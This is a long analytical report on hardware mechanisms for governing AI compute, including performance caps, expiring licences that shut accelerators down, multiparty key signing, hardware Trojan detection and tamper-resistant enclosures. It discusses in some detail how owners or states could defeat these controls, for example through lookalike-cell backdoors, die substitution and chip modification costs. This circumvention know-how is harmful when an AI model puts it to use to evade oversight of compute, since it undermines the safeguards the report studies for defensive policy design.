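How much this matters depends on the purpose of the cap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A developer held to a fixed cap would therefore keep falling behind uncapped rivals, even while its own models improved. That may be enough for a government that wants to preserve a lead, but it won't satisfy one that wants to keep everyone below a particular level of capability, because a fixed cap only delays somebody reaching that level.

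Better algorithms weaken speed caps in the same way. Tadepalli's main source estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, not counting hardware improvements. At that rate, better algorithms would offset the 34% slowdown from the Princeton simulations in about four months and the 51% slowdown in about seven. Even with an 80% slowdown, a throttled accelerator would be as useful in less than a year and a half as an unrestricted one is today.

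As each new generation of accelerators gets faster, a cap on their number allows more computation. A rule-setter can compensate by setting a lower number for new accelerators before they leave the factory. Better algorithms also let accelerators already in use do more, so keeping their cap equally strict requires a die whose limit can be lowered after the sale. Owners would then have to accept that the limit on their hardware might later become much tighter.

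## Shutdown: expiring licences and refusal to pass traffic

The most drastic limit a rule-setter can change after the sale is whether an accelerator runs at all. The rule-setter could send it a signed order to stop, but Petrie and colleagues note that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the hardware and can block the order. Petrie adds that a stolen or smuggled accelerator may be in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

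Designs for shutdown therefore let the accelerator run only while it has a current licence, and the authority stops it by not issuing another. Blocking the authority's messages no longer helps the owner, because it also blocks the new licence. The drawback is that an honest owner's accelerators also stop if a renewal fails to arrive.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out that some commercial hardware already needs licences of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features under licence. Licences would be harder to enforce on AI accelerators if some owners were willing to take the hardware apart.

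### How a licence exchange works

The licence check could be in a separate trusted die or in the accelerator itself. In Petrie's version, the exchange goes like this:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The owner sends the nonce to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce.
3. The owner takes the licence back to the chip. Any route will do, including a courier with a storage device.
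4. The chip uses the authority's public key to check the signature, and confirms that the licence matches the nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a set amount to its usage allowance. The allowance runs down as the accelerator works. At zero, the accelerator stops.

The public key can check signatures but not make them, so an owner who extracts it from the chip gains nothing.

Without the nonce, the owner could save one licence and reload it whenever the allowance ran out. Even after 3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> licences, the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any earlier one by accident is about 10<sup>−25</sup>.

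An earlier design by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, numbers the licences instead. Each licence names one chip, which accepts it only if its number is higher than the last one used. The chip must store that last number, so an owner who could restore its memory to an earlier state could reuse an old licence. Recording the number in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never repair would prevent this. However, an existing chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 60 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licences that last a month.

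Numbered licences do have an advantage for high-security sites. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, so that no secrets can leave by the same path. A diode that carries licences in would also block outgoing nonces, but numbered licences don't need them.

### Measuring when a licence has run out

A licence can expire after a set time or a set amount of use. Time limits need a clock that the owner can't slow down or set back, because otherwise a 90-day licence might never expire. The clock also has to keep running without external power, or the owner could pause the licence by unplugging the machine.

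Petrie's 2024 design avoids this problem by counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. Its example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Slowing the chip would make the licence last longer but would not let the chip do more work.

A limit on use does not guarantee that an accelerator will stop by a particular date. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave accelerators idle to save up their allowances. If the owner of 100,000 accelerators did this with half of them, those 50,000 could still run for the full length of their licences after a decision to stop. Owners could also stockpile unused licences. Petrie proposes that the authority issue new licences only after receiving signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier ones.

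In both of Petrie's designs, the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. This makes it harder to save up allowance, but a power cut could leave a whole data centre waiting for new licences.

Licences that expire after a set time suit a separate trusted die better than licences that expire after a set number of cycles, because the die could measure time with its own clock but would have to rely on the accelerator to report cycles. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences for a fixed number of FLOP, so a training run above a certain size would need a renewal to finish. The authority could then pause the run by refusing to renew the licence, but only if the chip counted its operations correctly.

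### How long a licence should last

The length of a licence determines how long an accelerator can keep running after the authority decides to stop it. The table shows how much work 100,000 accelerators could do in that time if each sustained 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

| Licence length | Most work possible after a decision to stop | Renewals per accelerator per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4 |
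| 30 days | 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 12 |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 52 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 365 |

With 90-day licences, the owner could complete seven training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before the last accelerator stopped, compared with less than a tenth of one run with one-day licences. These figures assume that every accelerator has just renewed its licence. If the renewal dates were spread evenly, both would be halved.

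Short licences make more work for operators, but the greater problem is outages. If the authority's computers failed for two days, every accelerator that depended on one-day licences would shut down. An owner with 90-day licences who always renewed a month early would not notice. However, a dishonest owner could use that same spare time to keep running after a decision to stop, because the chip only detects that no new licence has arrived and cannot distinguish an outage from a refusal to renew.

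Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with emergency delivery by satellite link or on physical storage devices. An authority could also issue long licences in normal times and short ones when the risk seemed higher. But the shorter limit would take effect only as the old licences ran out, so moving from 90-day to one-day licences could take 90 days.

If the owner cooperates, unplugging the accelerators is a simpler way to stop them quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests unplugging them, or the whole data centre, and letting inspectors confirm it with cameras or power measurements. Unplugging the whole data centre would also interrupt any unrelated computing there.

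### What an expired licence can take away

How well the dependence premise holds depends on what the trusted hardware withholds when a licence expires.

**Refusing traffic.** An Interlock on every external connection could stop passing data and instructions. A training run spread across many accelerators would halt almost immediately, because the accelerators need each other's results at every step. A model that fits on one accelerator could finish the calculation in progress, but it could not receive new questions or send out its answers.

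Refusing traffic does not destroy any work. A training job small enough for one accelerator could continue without a licence if it already had all its data and instructions. The owner could then collect the results if the authority later granted a new licence.

An Interlock that controls only some of the connections is much weaker. One in the network card, for example, could stop a training run that spans several racks, but not a large model running inside a single rack. It is therefore easier to make frontier training depend on a separate die than to make the use of already trained models depend on one.

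The restriction could also be partial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND proposal in which GPUs fall to 1% of their normal performance when their licences expire. Even then, 100,000 GPUs would have as much computing power as 1,000 unrestricted ones.

**Encrypting data needed to start.** An owner who disconnects the trusted die might be able to use the accelerator without it. To prevent this, the accelerator could depend on encrypted data that only the trusted hardware can unlock. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the accelerator's firmware or the finely tuned settings it needs to operate. They propose this as a response to tampering, in which breaking the enclosure would destroy the key.

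Withholding firmware might not stop an accelerator that had already loaded it, so the shutdown might not take effect until a restart. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all of their devices, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

**Destroying the chip.** Permanent damage is the strongest form of shutdown, but it would be far too drastic a response to a lost message or a clerical error. In the flexHEG design, only tampering triggers destruction. Petrie and colleagues keep the destruction mechanism separate from the Guarantee Processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

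### Putting the licence check inside the accelerator

Petrie's 2024 proposal would have added licensing to the accelerator's own firmware, so it did not need a separate die and might have worked on accelerators already sold. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. NVIDIA's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the main security features needed, including checks that reject unsigned or outdated firmware.

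Petrie thought this would probably be simpler than NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of work. But an owner who got past the single firmware check would defeat the whole scheme.

The embedded off-switches that Petrie proposed in September 2025 avoid this weakness because each of the thousands of security blocks generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance. Each block also performs a small, essential task, such as computing part of an addition or sending data left or right at a junction. When its allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing that task and the accelerator produces wrong results. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

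The signature check takes up most of each block. A published circuit for it uses fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, while the random number generator needs about 70. At this size, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

The blocks in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would need a billion licences for each renewal, or about 11,600 per second if they were renewed daily. The nonces could also leak data, because someone could disguise data as random numbers and send it out of the building. Petrie estimates that the nonces would take up about 10 kilobytes per accelerator, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each would take up 160 kilobytes, or 16 gigabytes per renewal for all 100,000 accelerators. Owners of data centres with no outside connections might reasonably object to letting that much data out.

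Petrie suggests using several types of block, in case someone finds a weakness in one. One type uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each monthly licence must include 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, someone who had kept them all might know half of the secret. A new licence would then contain about 25 unknown bits, or 2<sup>25</sup> possible values. At one guess per second, trying them all would take just over a year and gain one month of use.

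Petrie does not report a simulation, a detailed layout or a manufactured chip for this design. The blocks would take up little space but could complicate the accelerator's physical design and make it less reliable. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1% of accelerators with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failed block, and a single failure could be enough to spoil the results. Petrie expects that existing methods for preventing faults in other chip components would reduce this risk.

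The embedded design achieves dependence without controlling the accelerator's traffic, but the rule-setter again has to rely on the accelerator's designer and manufacturer.

### Stolen keys, lost keys and abuse of the power to shut down

Anyone who steals the authority's private key can issue unlimited licences. With embedded blocks, the damage would be hard to repair, because the matching public key is part of the circuit and nobody can replace it in accelerators already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, so that one theft would not unlock every accelerator. In the 2024 design, the manufacturer's firmware key is just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to approve firmware that doesn't check for a licence.

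If someone destroys all copies of the private key, the accelerators will stop when their allowances run out, and nobody will be able to restart them. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy to guard.

The authority could also require signatures from several independent parties. If a licence needs *k* signatures out of a possible *n*, a thief has to steal *k* keys. Licensing becomes impossible if *n* − *k* + 1 keys are lost, and the same number of parties can shut down an accelerator by refusing to sign. With five parties, the options include:

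| Signatures needed | Keys a thief needs | Lost keys or refusals that cause a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All 5 | 5 | 1 |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the main objection to remote shutdown is the geopolitical leverage it would give one authority, which many states would find unacceptable. For example, a government could use licences meant for safety to win a trade dispute.

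To prevent this, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests accepting a licence from any one of several major states. An accelerator would then stop only if all of them refused. This could work against smugglers or terrorists, whom none of the states wants to supply, but it would not work against one of the states itself, which could keep signing licences for its own accelerators.

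Requiring every state to sign would solve that problem but give each one a veto. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger with compulsory firmware updates. A state that had secretly removed the restrictions from its own accelerators could refuse to sign the next update, and everyone else's would shut down. Letting a majority extend the existing permission would prevent one state from doing this, but with only three states, two could still combine against the third. Aarne and Petrie also see a possible benefit in a veto, because states that were behind in AI could use it to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

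According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control over training runs, and it is unclear what should happen if a party fails to respond.

Another safeguard is to guarantee some computing that no authority can switch off. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing small clusters with little outside bandwidth, or models that the authorities have approved as safe. This would limit the harm from a mistaken or coercive shutdown. But the guarantee would be difficult to withdraw if an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, and owners could refuse an update that fixed a loophole. Petrie and Aarne add that the right amount is hard to choose, because the guarantee must protect more than a few people without weakening the shutdown too much.

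A shutdown can work even if the accelerator's location is unknown, which makes licensing attractive against smuggling. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that disables accelerators in unauthorised locations, to reduce the number of working smuggled chips rather than stop every one.

Governments might also hide accelerators by claiming to have lost them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that other states could regain confidence if the authority refused to license the missing accelerators and could prove it. Anyone can confirm that a licence exists by checking its signature, but proving that nobody has issued one would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key, including the backups.

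## Whether the trusted die itself can be trusted

A hidden change to the trusted die could defeat any log, cap or licence that depends on it, so both the rule-setter and the owner need to know that the manufacturer built it as claimed. Separate silicon is supposed to make this easier to check, because the trusted die can be small and simple, and a different factory can make it on an older process. Petrie and Aarne add that a dedicated Guarantee Processor does not need to be as fast as the accelerator, and that its designers could publish everything without revealing trade secrets.

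### The cost of keeping up with an accelerator

The trusted die may not stay small. Petrie and Aarne want the Guarantee Processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing blocks on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU, though they say a less powerful one could work. As a rough guide to size, 1/192 of the 336 billion transistors in NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is 1.75 billion, more than 40,000 times as many as in one of Petrie's embedded off-switches.

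An Interlock also has to encrypt traffic as fast as it arrives. The version in the network card would need to handle 100 to 200 gigabytes per second, and the best current cards already reach 100. Rubin's NVLink traffic is 36 times as fast as those cards, and its memory traffic is 220 times as fast. An older process makes these speeds harder to reach because its transistors are larger and slower.

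Petrie and Aarne prefer a compromise in which the Guarantee Processor has access to a buffer and controls the encryption circuits, while other hardware moves the data at high speed. The processor could then stay fairly simple. But somebody still has to check the high-speed hardware, since a hidden path around the buffer would let traffic through uninspected.

### Where a Trojan could get in

NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) associates hardware Trojans mainly with the early stages of design and manufacturing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey of defences, covers threats from design through to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends that neutral authorities carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips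 whose compromise would do the most harm.

Cankaya and colleagues summarise the survey's conclusion as applying to a "high-capability adversary", and mention three of the risks:

- A designer may buy a ready-made circuit block that contains malicious logic.
- A factory may alter the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, without changing the visible layout.
- Someone may substitute a different die when assembling the package.

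Nobody can repair any of these with an update once the chip is in use.

Die substitution is a particular problem for a separate trusted die, because an attacker can't swap a block on the accelerator die without replacing the whole accelerator. Even if inspectors examined every wafer and found nothing wrong, the packaging firm could still install a different die. Inspectors would therefore have to sample finished packages as well as dies at the factory.

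### Publishing the design

An open design lets outsiders look for mistakes and backdoors before manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on existing open projects such as OpenTitan, a root-of-trust design. They are wary of adapting commercial security chips, because companies usually design these for lower stakes and under pressure to release them quickly.

Reviewers can still miss a weakness in a design they can read. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. To make hiding a weakness harder, they propose that rival states design the die together and justify every choice to each other. This should work better for the processor's logic, which engineers can check mathematically, than for its physical protection, which has much less established science behind it.

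Publication also does not show that the factory followed the design. For that, someone has to examine the finished silicon.

### Comparing chips with their designs

Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in every thousand for extensive testing, including detailed imaging.

By the same formula as for random checks of the gateway's records, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one altered device if 1,000 have been altered and a 95% chance if 3,000 have, but only about a 10% chance if 100 have. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against someone who needs thousands of altered accelerators for a secret training run, but a poor one against someone who wants to smuggle out a powerful model, which Aarne and Petrie say might take only one compromised device.

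Sampling also works only if inspectors can recognise an altered device. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). A Red Team made ten small changes to the layout of each of four chips, so that the layouts no longer matched the silicon. The changes affected 40 of about 3.4 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip's logic. Some changes added a logic cell where the chip had only filler, and others replaced one logic cell with another.

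To find the differences, the Blue Team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the exposed cells with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the pictures with the layout.

| Manufacturing process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
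| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The Blue Team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four. This supports making the trusted die on an older process, although the die needs a newer one to be fast enough.

Imaging is also slow, and it destroys the die. The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was just under one square millimetre, so a die of 100 square millimetres would take one microscope about five months at the same rate. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving the most thorough imaging for a random part of the sample. But if inspectors imaged only a tenth of the sample, their chance of examining at least one of 1,000 altered devices would fall from 63% to about 10%.

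CASA's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, an account from the researchers' university, suggests that specialised microscopes, clean rooms and machine learning could improve the detection rate. However, some of the same researchers later found a problem that sharper pictures alone may not solve. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) searched the same pictures for cells that look alike but do different things. They found such pairs in all four processes, with more in the newer ones. In most pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other.

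The Red Team had placed its changes at random, but a real attacker could choose replacements that look like the originals. Dorschel and colleagues used this approach to design a backdoor for Ibex, an open processor core that OpenTitan uses. The backdoor lets a program gain privileges it should not have, and would be invisible in images like those from 2023. Methods that reveal dopants might expose some of the swaps, but using them across a whole die would be expensive and difficult.

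Designers can prevent this particular attack more cheaply by identifying the lookalike cells in advance and leaving them out, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on a chip's size or speed. Doing this for a small trusted die would be much easier than persuading NVIDIA to redesign a GPU. The researchers' improved comparison method also found every change the Red Team had made and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

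Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another, which a single person with access to the design files could do. A malicious factory could also change the dopants or large parts of the layout. The researchers write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker with no restrictions. Imaging is therefore better at ruling out tampering by a dishonest employee than by a state that controls the factory.

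### Watching the factory and testing every die

Because imaging can cover only a sample, Aarne and Petrie also propose supervising production. The factory's equipment would make only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change. Cameras and staff from each group of states would watch the work. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every die, and customers would receive randomly assigned devices so that an attacker could not arrange to buy a compromised batch.

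*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could begin monitoring chip factories within a year. More demanding audits may take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level scheme whose top level includes destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring for active deception. The scheme's designers describe its highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

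Ordinary tests of whether a die gives the right outputs are quick enough to run on every die. But a Trojan can stay dormant until a particular signal activates it, which testers are unlikely to send by chance. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes an intermediate step, in which automated equipment measures every chip's power use and sends the suspicious ones for closer inspection. The paper's example is the small controllers in a drone, so it offers little evidence of how well this would work for a die that handles an accelerator's traffic.

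### Reprogrammable logic

Another option is to build some or all of the trusted die from reprogrammable logic, a grid of general-purpose circuits that the user configures after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne argue that inspectors may find irregularities more easily because the grid is so regular. They also argue that many Trojans become impractical because many different configurations perform the same function, so the manufacturer cannot know in advance which part of the grid will do the sensitive work.

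This protection does not cover the fixed circuits around the grid, such as those that load the configuration or connect the chip to the outside. A Trojan there could change the configuration after auditors had approved it. Reprogrammable logic is also slower and larger than fixed circuits that do the same task, so it might be better suited to checking signatures and rules than to encrypting thousands of gigabytes per second.

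### Processors that check each other

A designer could buy processors from several manufacturers and compare their outputs instead of finding one manufacturer that everyone trusts. Engineers already do this in safety-critical machines to catch faults.

Suppose two rival groups of states each make a processor, and the accelerator can send data only if both processors allow it. If one processor has a backdoor that allows a forbidden transfer, the other still blocks it. But if either processor wrongly blocks a permitted transfer, the accelerator stops. This arrangement protects the rule-setter from a processor that allows too much, but the rival group can still sabotage the owner's accelerator.

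With three processors and a majority vote, one dishonest processor can neither approve a forbidden transfer nor block a permitted one, but two that collude can do both. If there are only two rival groups, they have to agree on who makes the third processor, which brings back part of the original problem.

Voting also doesn't help if all the processors follow the same flawed design. A circuit has to compare the processors' answers, and Aarne and Petrie note that the groups would still need to trust the enclosure around it. They suggest nesting several enclosures from different groups. Duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the total, which they don't think rules out the approach.

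### Approving changes to the rules

If the wrong people can change the die's rules, they can use it against its owner, even if it was built honestly. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the die accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, as with jointly signed licences.

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan each have a key, and any four of them can change the rules. Someone submits an update that lowers the limit on cluster size. It carries signatures from the United States, the European Union and Japan, a second one from Japan, and one from a company. The die would handle it as follows:

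1. It computes the hash of the update, which is what the parties have signed.
2. It ignores the company's signature, because the company is not on its list.
3. It counts Japan only once.
4. It checks the remaining signatures with the public keys of the three parties.
5. It finds three valid signatures, one too few, and keeps the old rules.

If India then signs, the die accepts the update, even though China has not agreed. Blocking it would have taken two refusals. (Aarne and Petrie's figure of *n* − *k* would be one, but a single refusal leaves four signatures, which is enough.)

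Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one, other states could write rules that slow down their chips or models. If every party had a veto, the rules would be only as strict as the party least worried about the risk would accept, and agreeing on them would take longer. The number of signatures required could also depend on the change, so that three might be enough to adjust a limit within an agreed range, while four might be needed to replace the whole system.

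An update can also change who approves later ones. In the example, four parties could sign an update that removes the fifth from the list, unless the die's permanent circuits prevent it. A signature scheme also can't protect against a dishonest factory. If the factory has hidden a sixth key in the die, whoever holds it may be able to change the rules alone.

### Avoiding a jointly trusted processor

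Cankaya and colleagues argue that it would be better not to need a processor that both sides trust. Their gateway sends a verifier hashes of everything that crosses the edge of a data centre. It uses some devices that only the owner trusts and others that only the verifier trusts, and each side can check the other's devices.

For example, the hashes travel to the verifier as light in an optical fibre. A passive splitter, a piece of glass with no processor in it, sends a copy of the light to the owner. The owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else. Another splitter lets the verifier check that the owner's equipment has not altered the hashes on the way.

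The gateway also needs random numbers that neither side can control. Each side chooses a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The gateway then combines the two by writing 1 where their digits differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

This removes much of the manufacturing problem, because hashing has one right answer that both sides can compute independently, so a Trojan that changed the hashes would produce a visible mismatch. The approach would be harder to apply to shutdown, because both sides could see that a device had wrongly cut off an accelerator only after the accelerator had stopped. The design also relies on physical monitoring to make sure that the data centre has no other connections.

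### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

A dispute over NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, shows how seriously a buyer may take the risk of a backdoor. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on NVIDIA's blog that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

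US lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act that May to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the bill as drafted in November 2026 would require a way to track where the chips are. It lists three:

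| Method | New function in the chip? |
|---|---|
| Inspections of the facilities that house the chips | No |
| Statements from companies about where their chips are | No |
| Signals that a GPU sends to show its location | Yes |

None of these methods requires a chip to record its workloads, limit its performance or shut down, and none requires a separate trusted die. The bill is therefore much narrower than the policies flexHEG is meant to enforce. But the buyer would still have a chip whose design they can't inspect, with a location signal that a foreign government had demanded.

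The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

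In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the annual US defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills. The main one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. On 9 December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the package had gained further support from lawmakers.

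An openly designed trusted die would answer part of China's complaint, because Chinese engineers could read the design and examine samples. It would not answer NVIDIA's objection to kill switches, because the die is a kill switch by design if the policy includes shutdown. Inspection can only confirm who can use it.

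## When the owner tampers with the hardware

Even if the trusted die is sound when it leaves the factory, its owner then has years of unsupervised access to it and can open servers, hire specialists and practise on spare units. The designers of the original interposers did not address physical tampering because their customers could guard the room. Enforcing a compute-use policy against the owner requires a secure enclosure, a physical barrier that either shows tampering or responds to it by erasing keys or disabling the accelerator.

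### Three kinds of owner

Petrie and Aarne consider three kinds of owner with a reason to tamper: a company hiding from its regulator, a state hiding a breach of a treaty, and a state breaking a treaty openly.

The company has to worry about whistleblowers, so it would probably involve only a few trusted employees. It would tamper with no more accelerators than it could plausibly report as lost, and it might prefer firmware flaws that it could later pass off as ordinary bugs. But conspiracies inside companies can grow large. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars wrongly pass their tests.

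A state hiding a breach could assign hundreds of specialists to it, and keeping such work secret is a core skill of its security services. The state may also have helped design the enclosure, since rival states would want a say in it, and could have argued for a feature it already knew how to defeat. It would still have to avoid detection by surprise inspections and foreign intelligence agencies.

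A state that openly breaks the treaty can put thousands of experts to work on the hardware and does not care what inspectors find, so the enclosure has to disable the accelerator when someone breaks in.

Petrie and Aarne want to make circumvention not worthwhile for most adversaries in most circumstances, rather than to achieve perfect security. One of their precedents is the Biological Weapons Convention, where they credit surprise inspections with making cheating less worthwhile. This precedent is not encouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while party to the treaty.

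*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects companies to look mainly for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can address. For states, it considers sabotage during manufacture a more serious threat than opening chips one by one, and it would settle for inspectors being able to detect tampering afterwards, as in nuclear verification.

### One device or thousands

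The owner first has to find a method that works, which might take years and ruin many devices, and then has to repeat it on each accelerator:

total cost = *F* + *n* × *c*

Here *F* is the cost of finding the method, *n* is the number of accelerators and *c* is the cost of altering each one. *c* hardly matters to an owner who wants to steal one secret, such as another developer's model running on the owner's hardware, because opening one device may be enough. It matters more to an owner who wants to escape a cap or a licence, because that may require altering thousands of devices.

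There is little public evidence about *c*. In a forum post, jonathan h estimated that a single physical modification to one chip would probably cost less than $1,000. This figure is rough and contested, and jonathan h is an interested party who recruits for TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware. The estimate covers laboratory work on a bare chip, not the cost of getting through an enclosure or finding out what to change.

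The table applies this figure to an owner with 100,000 accelerators, assuming that inspectors examine 500 of them at random and always recognise tampering.

| Owner's aim | Accelerators altered | Chance that inspectors find one | Laboratory cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal one secret | 1 | 0.5% | $1,000 |
| Carry data between two approved clusters | 10 | 5% | $10,000 |
| Run 10,000 accelerators without a licence | 10,000 | Almost 100% | $10 million |
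| Free every accelerator | 100,000 | Almost 100% | $100 million |

Like sampling at the factory, inspections are much better at catching large-scale tampering than at finding a few altered devices, which is a problem for caps on cluster size.

An owner who tampers openly can ignore the inspections and consider only the cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it economically implausible to alter thousands of chips individually, even for highly capable adversaries. That claim is hard to reconcile with a cost of $1,000 per chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier AI from the most capable states, assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Altering 100,000 accelerators at $1,000 each would take a tenth of that $1 billion. The cost per chip, *c*, would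 have to be about $10,000 to use up the whole budget, or less if finding the method was expensive.

Petrie and Aarne note that, besides money, tampering is limited by the supply of equipment, the time each modification takes and how often it succeeds. The $1,000 estimate includes about a day of preparation per chip. At one chip a day each, 100 laboratories would need almost three years to modify 100,000 chips, though they would presumably get faster with practice. Failures could cost more than the laboratory work. If half the attempts destroyed the accelerator, the owner would lose one for every one successfully modified.

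A flaw in the trusted die's firmware or rules would reduce *c* to almost nothing, whatever the enclosure, because the owner could exploit it on every accelerator without opening any of them.

### A separate guard or an embedded one

Designers disagree about whether the guard should be a separate component or part of the accelerator.

Petrie and colleagues argue for a separate Guarantee Processor, which shares a sealed enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. Rival states can examine its published design. Breaking into the enclosure erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the accelerator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this arrangement easier to harden than security circuits spread across the chip, because the designers can concentrate their defences on a single barrier. It recommends the enclosed processor for international verification.

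The weak point is the connection between the trusted die and the accelerator. An owner who gets through the enclosure undetected might be able to disconnect the trusted die or feed it false information. The enclosure therefore has to cover the trusted die, the accelerator and every connection between them, and the whole scheme fails if the enclosure does.

Petrie has also made the best case for embedding. If the accelerator contains thousands of small off-switches, an attacker has no single connection to cut and would have to disable most of the switches. Petrie's main goal is to stop a secret, well-funded non-state group, perhaps with a budget of $1 billion, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation; resisting a state is a more ambitious goal.

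The laboratory equipment behind the $1,000 estimate costs at least $100 an hour to rent, and a single modification takes less than an hour. With this redundancy, even if each modification took only six minutes, disabling 5,001 of 10,000 switches would take 500 hours and cost about $50,000 per accelerator, or $500 million for 10,000 accelerators. The failure rate would be an even bigger obstacle. If each modification had a 99.9% chance of success and any failure ruined the accelerator, fewer than 1% of accelerators would survive all 5,001.

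This calculation assumes that an attacker has to defeat the switches one at a time, but a shared design flaw could let the attacker defeat many of them at once. Petrie argues that the circuits on advanced chips are too small for most common editing equipment, but jonathan h replies that they are still within its limits.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects that 40,000 transistors per switch looks too few once designers add protection against induced errors and information leaks. But even if each switch needed three times as many, 10,000 switches would take up only 1.5% of an H100. The extra design work may be a bigger problem than the space.

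The more serious objection is that the rule-setter has to trust the accelerator's maker. Petrie wants auditors to check the physical layout and confirm that no useful path avoids the switches. They would have to understand the secret design well enough to notice a path that someone had left open on purpose.

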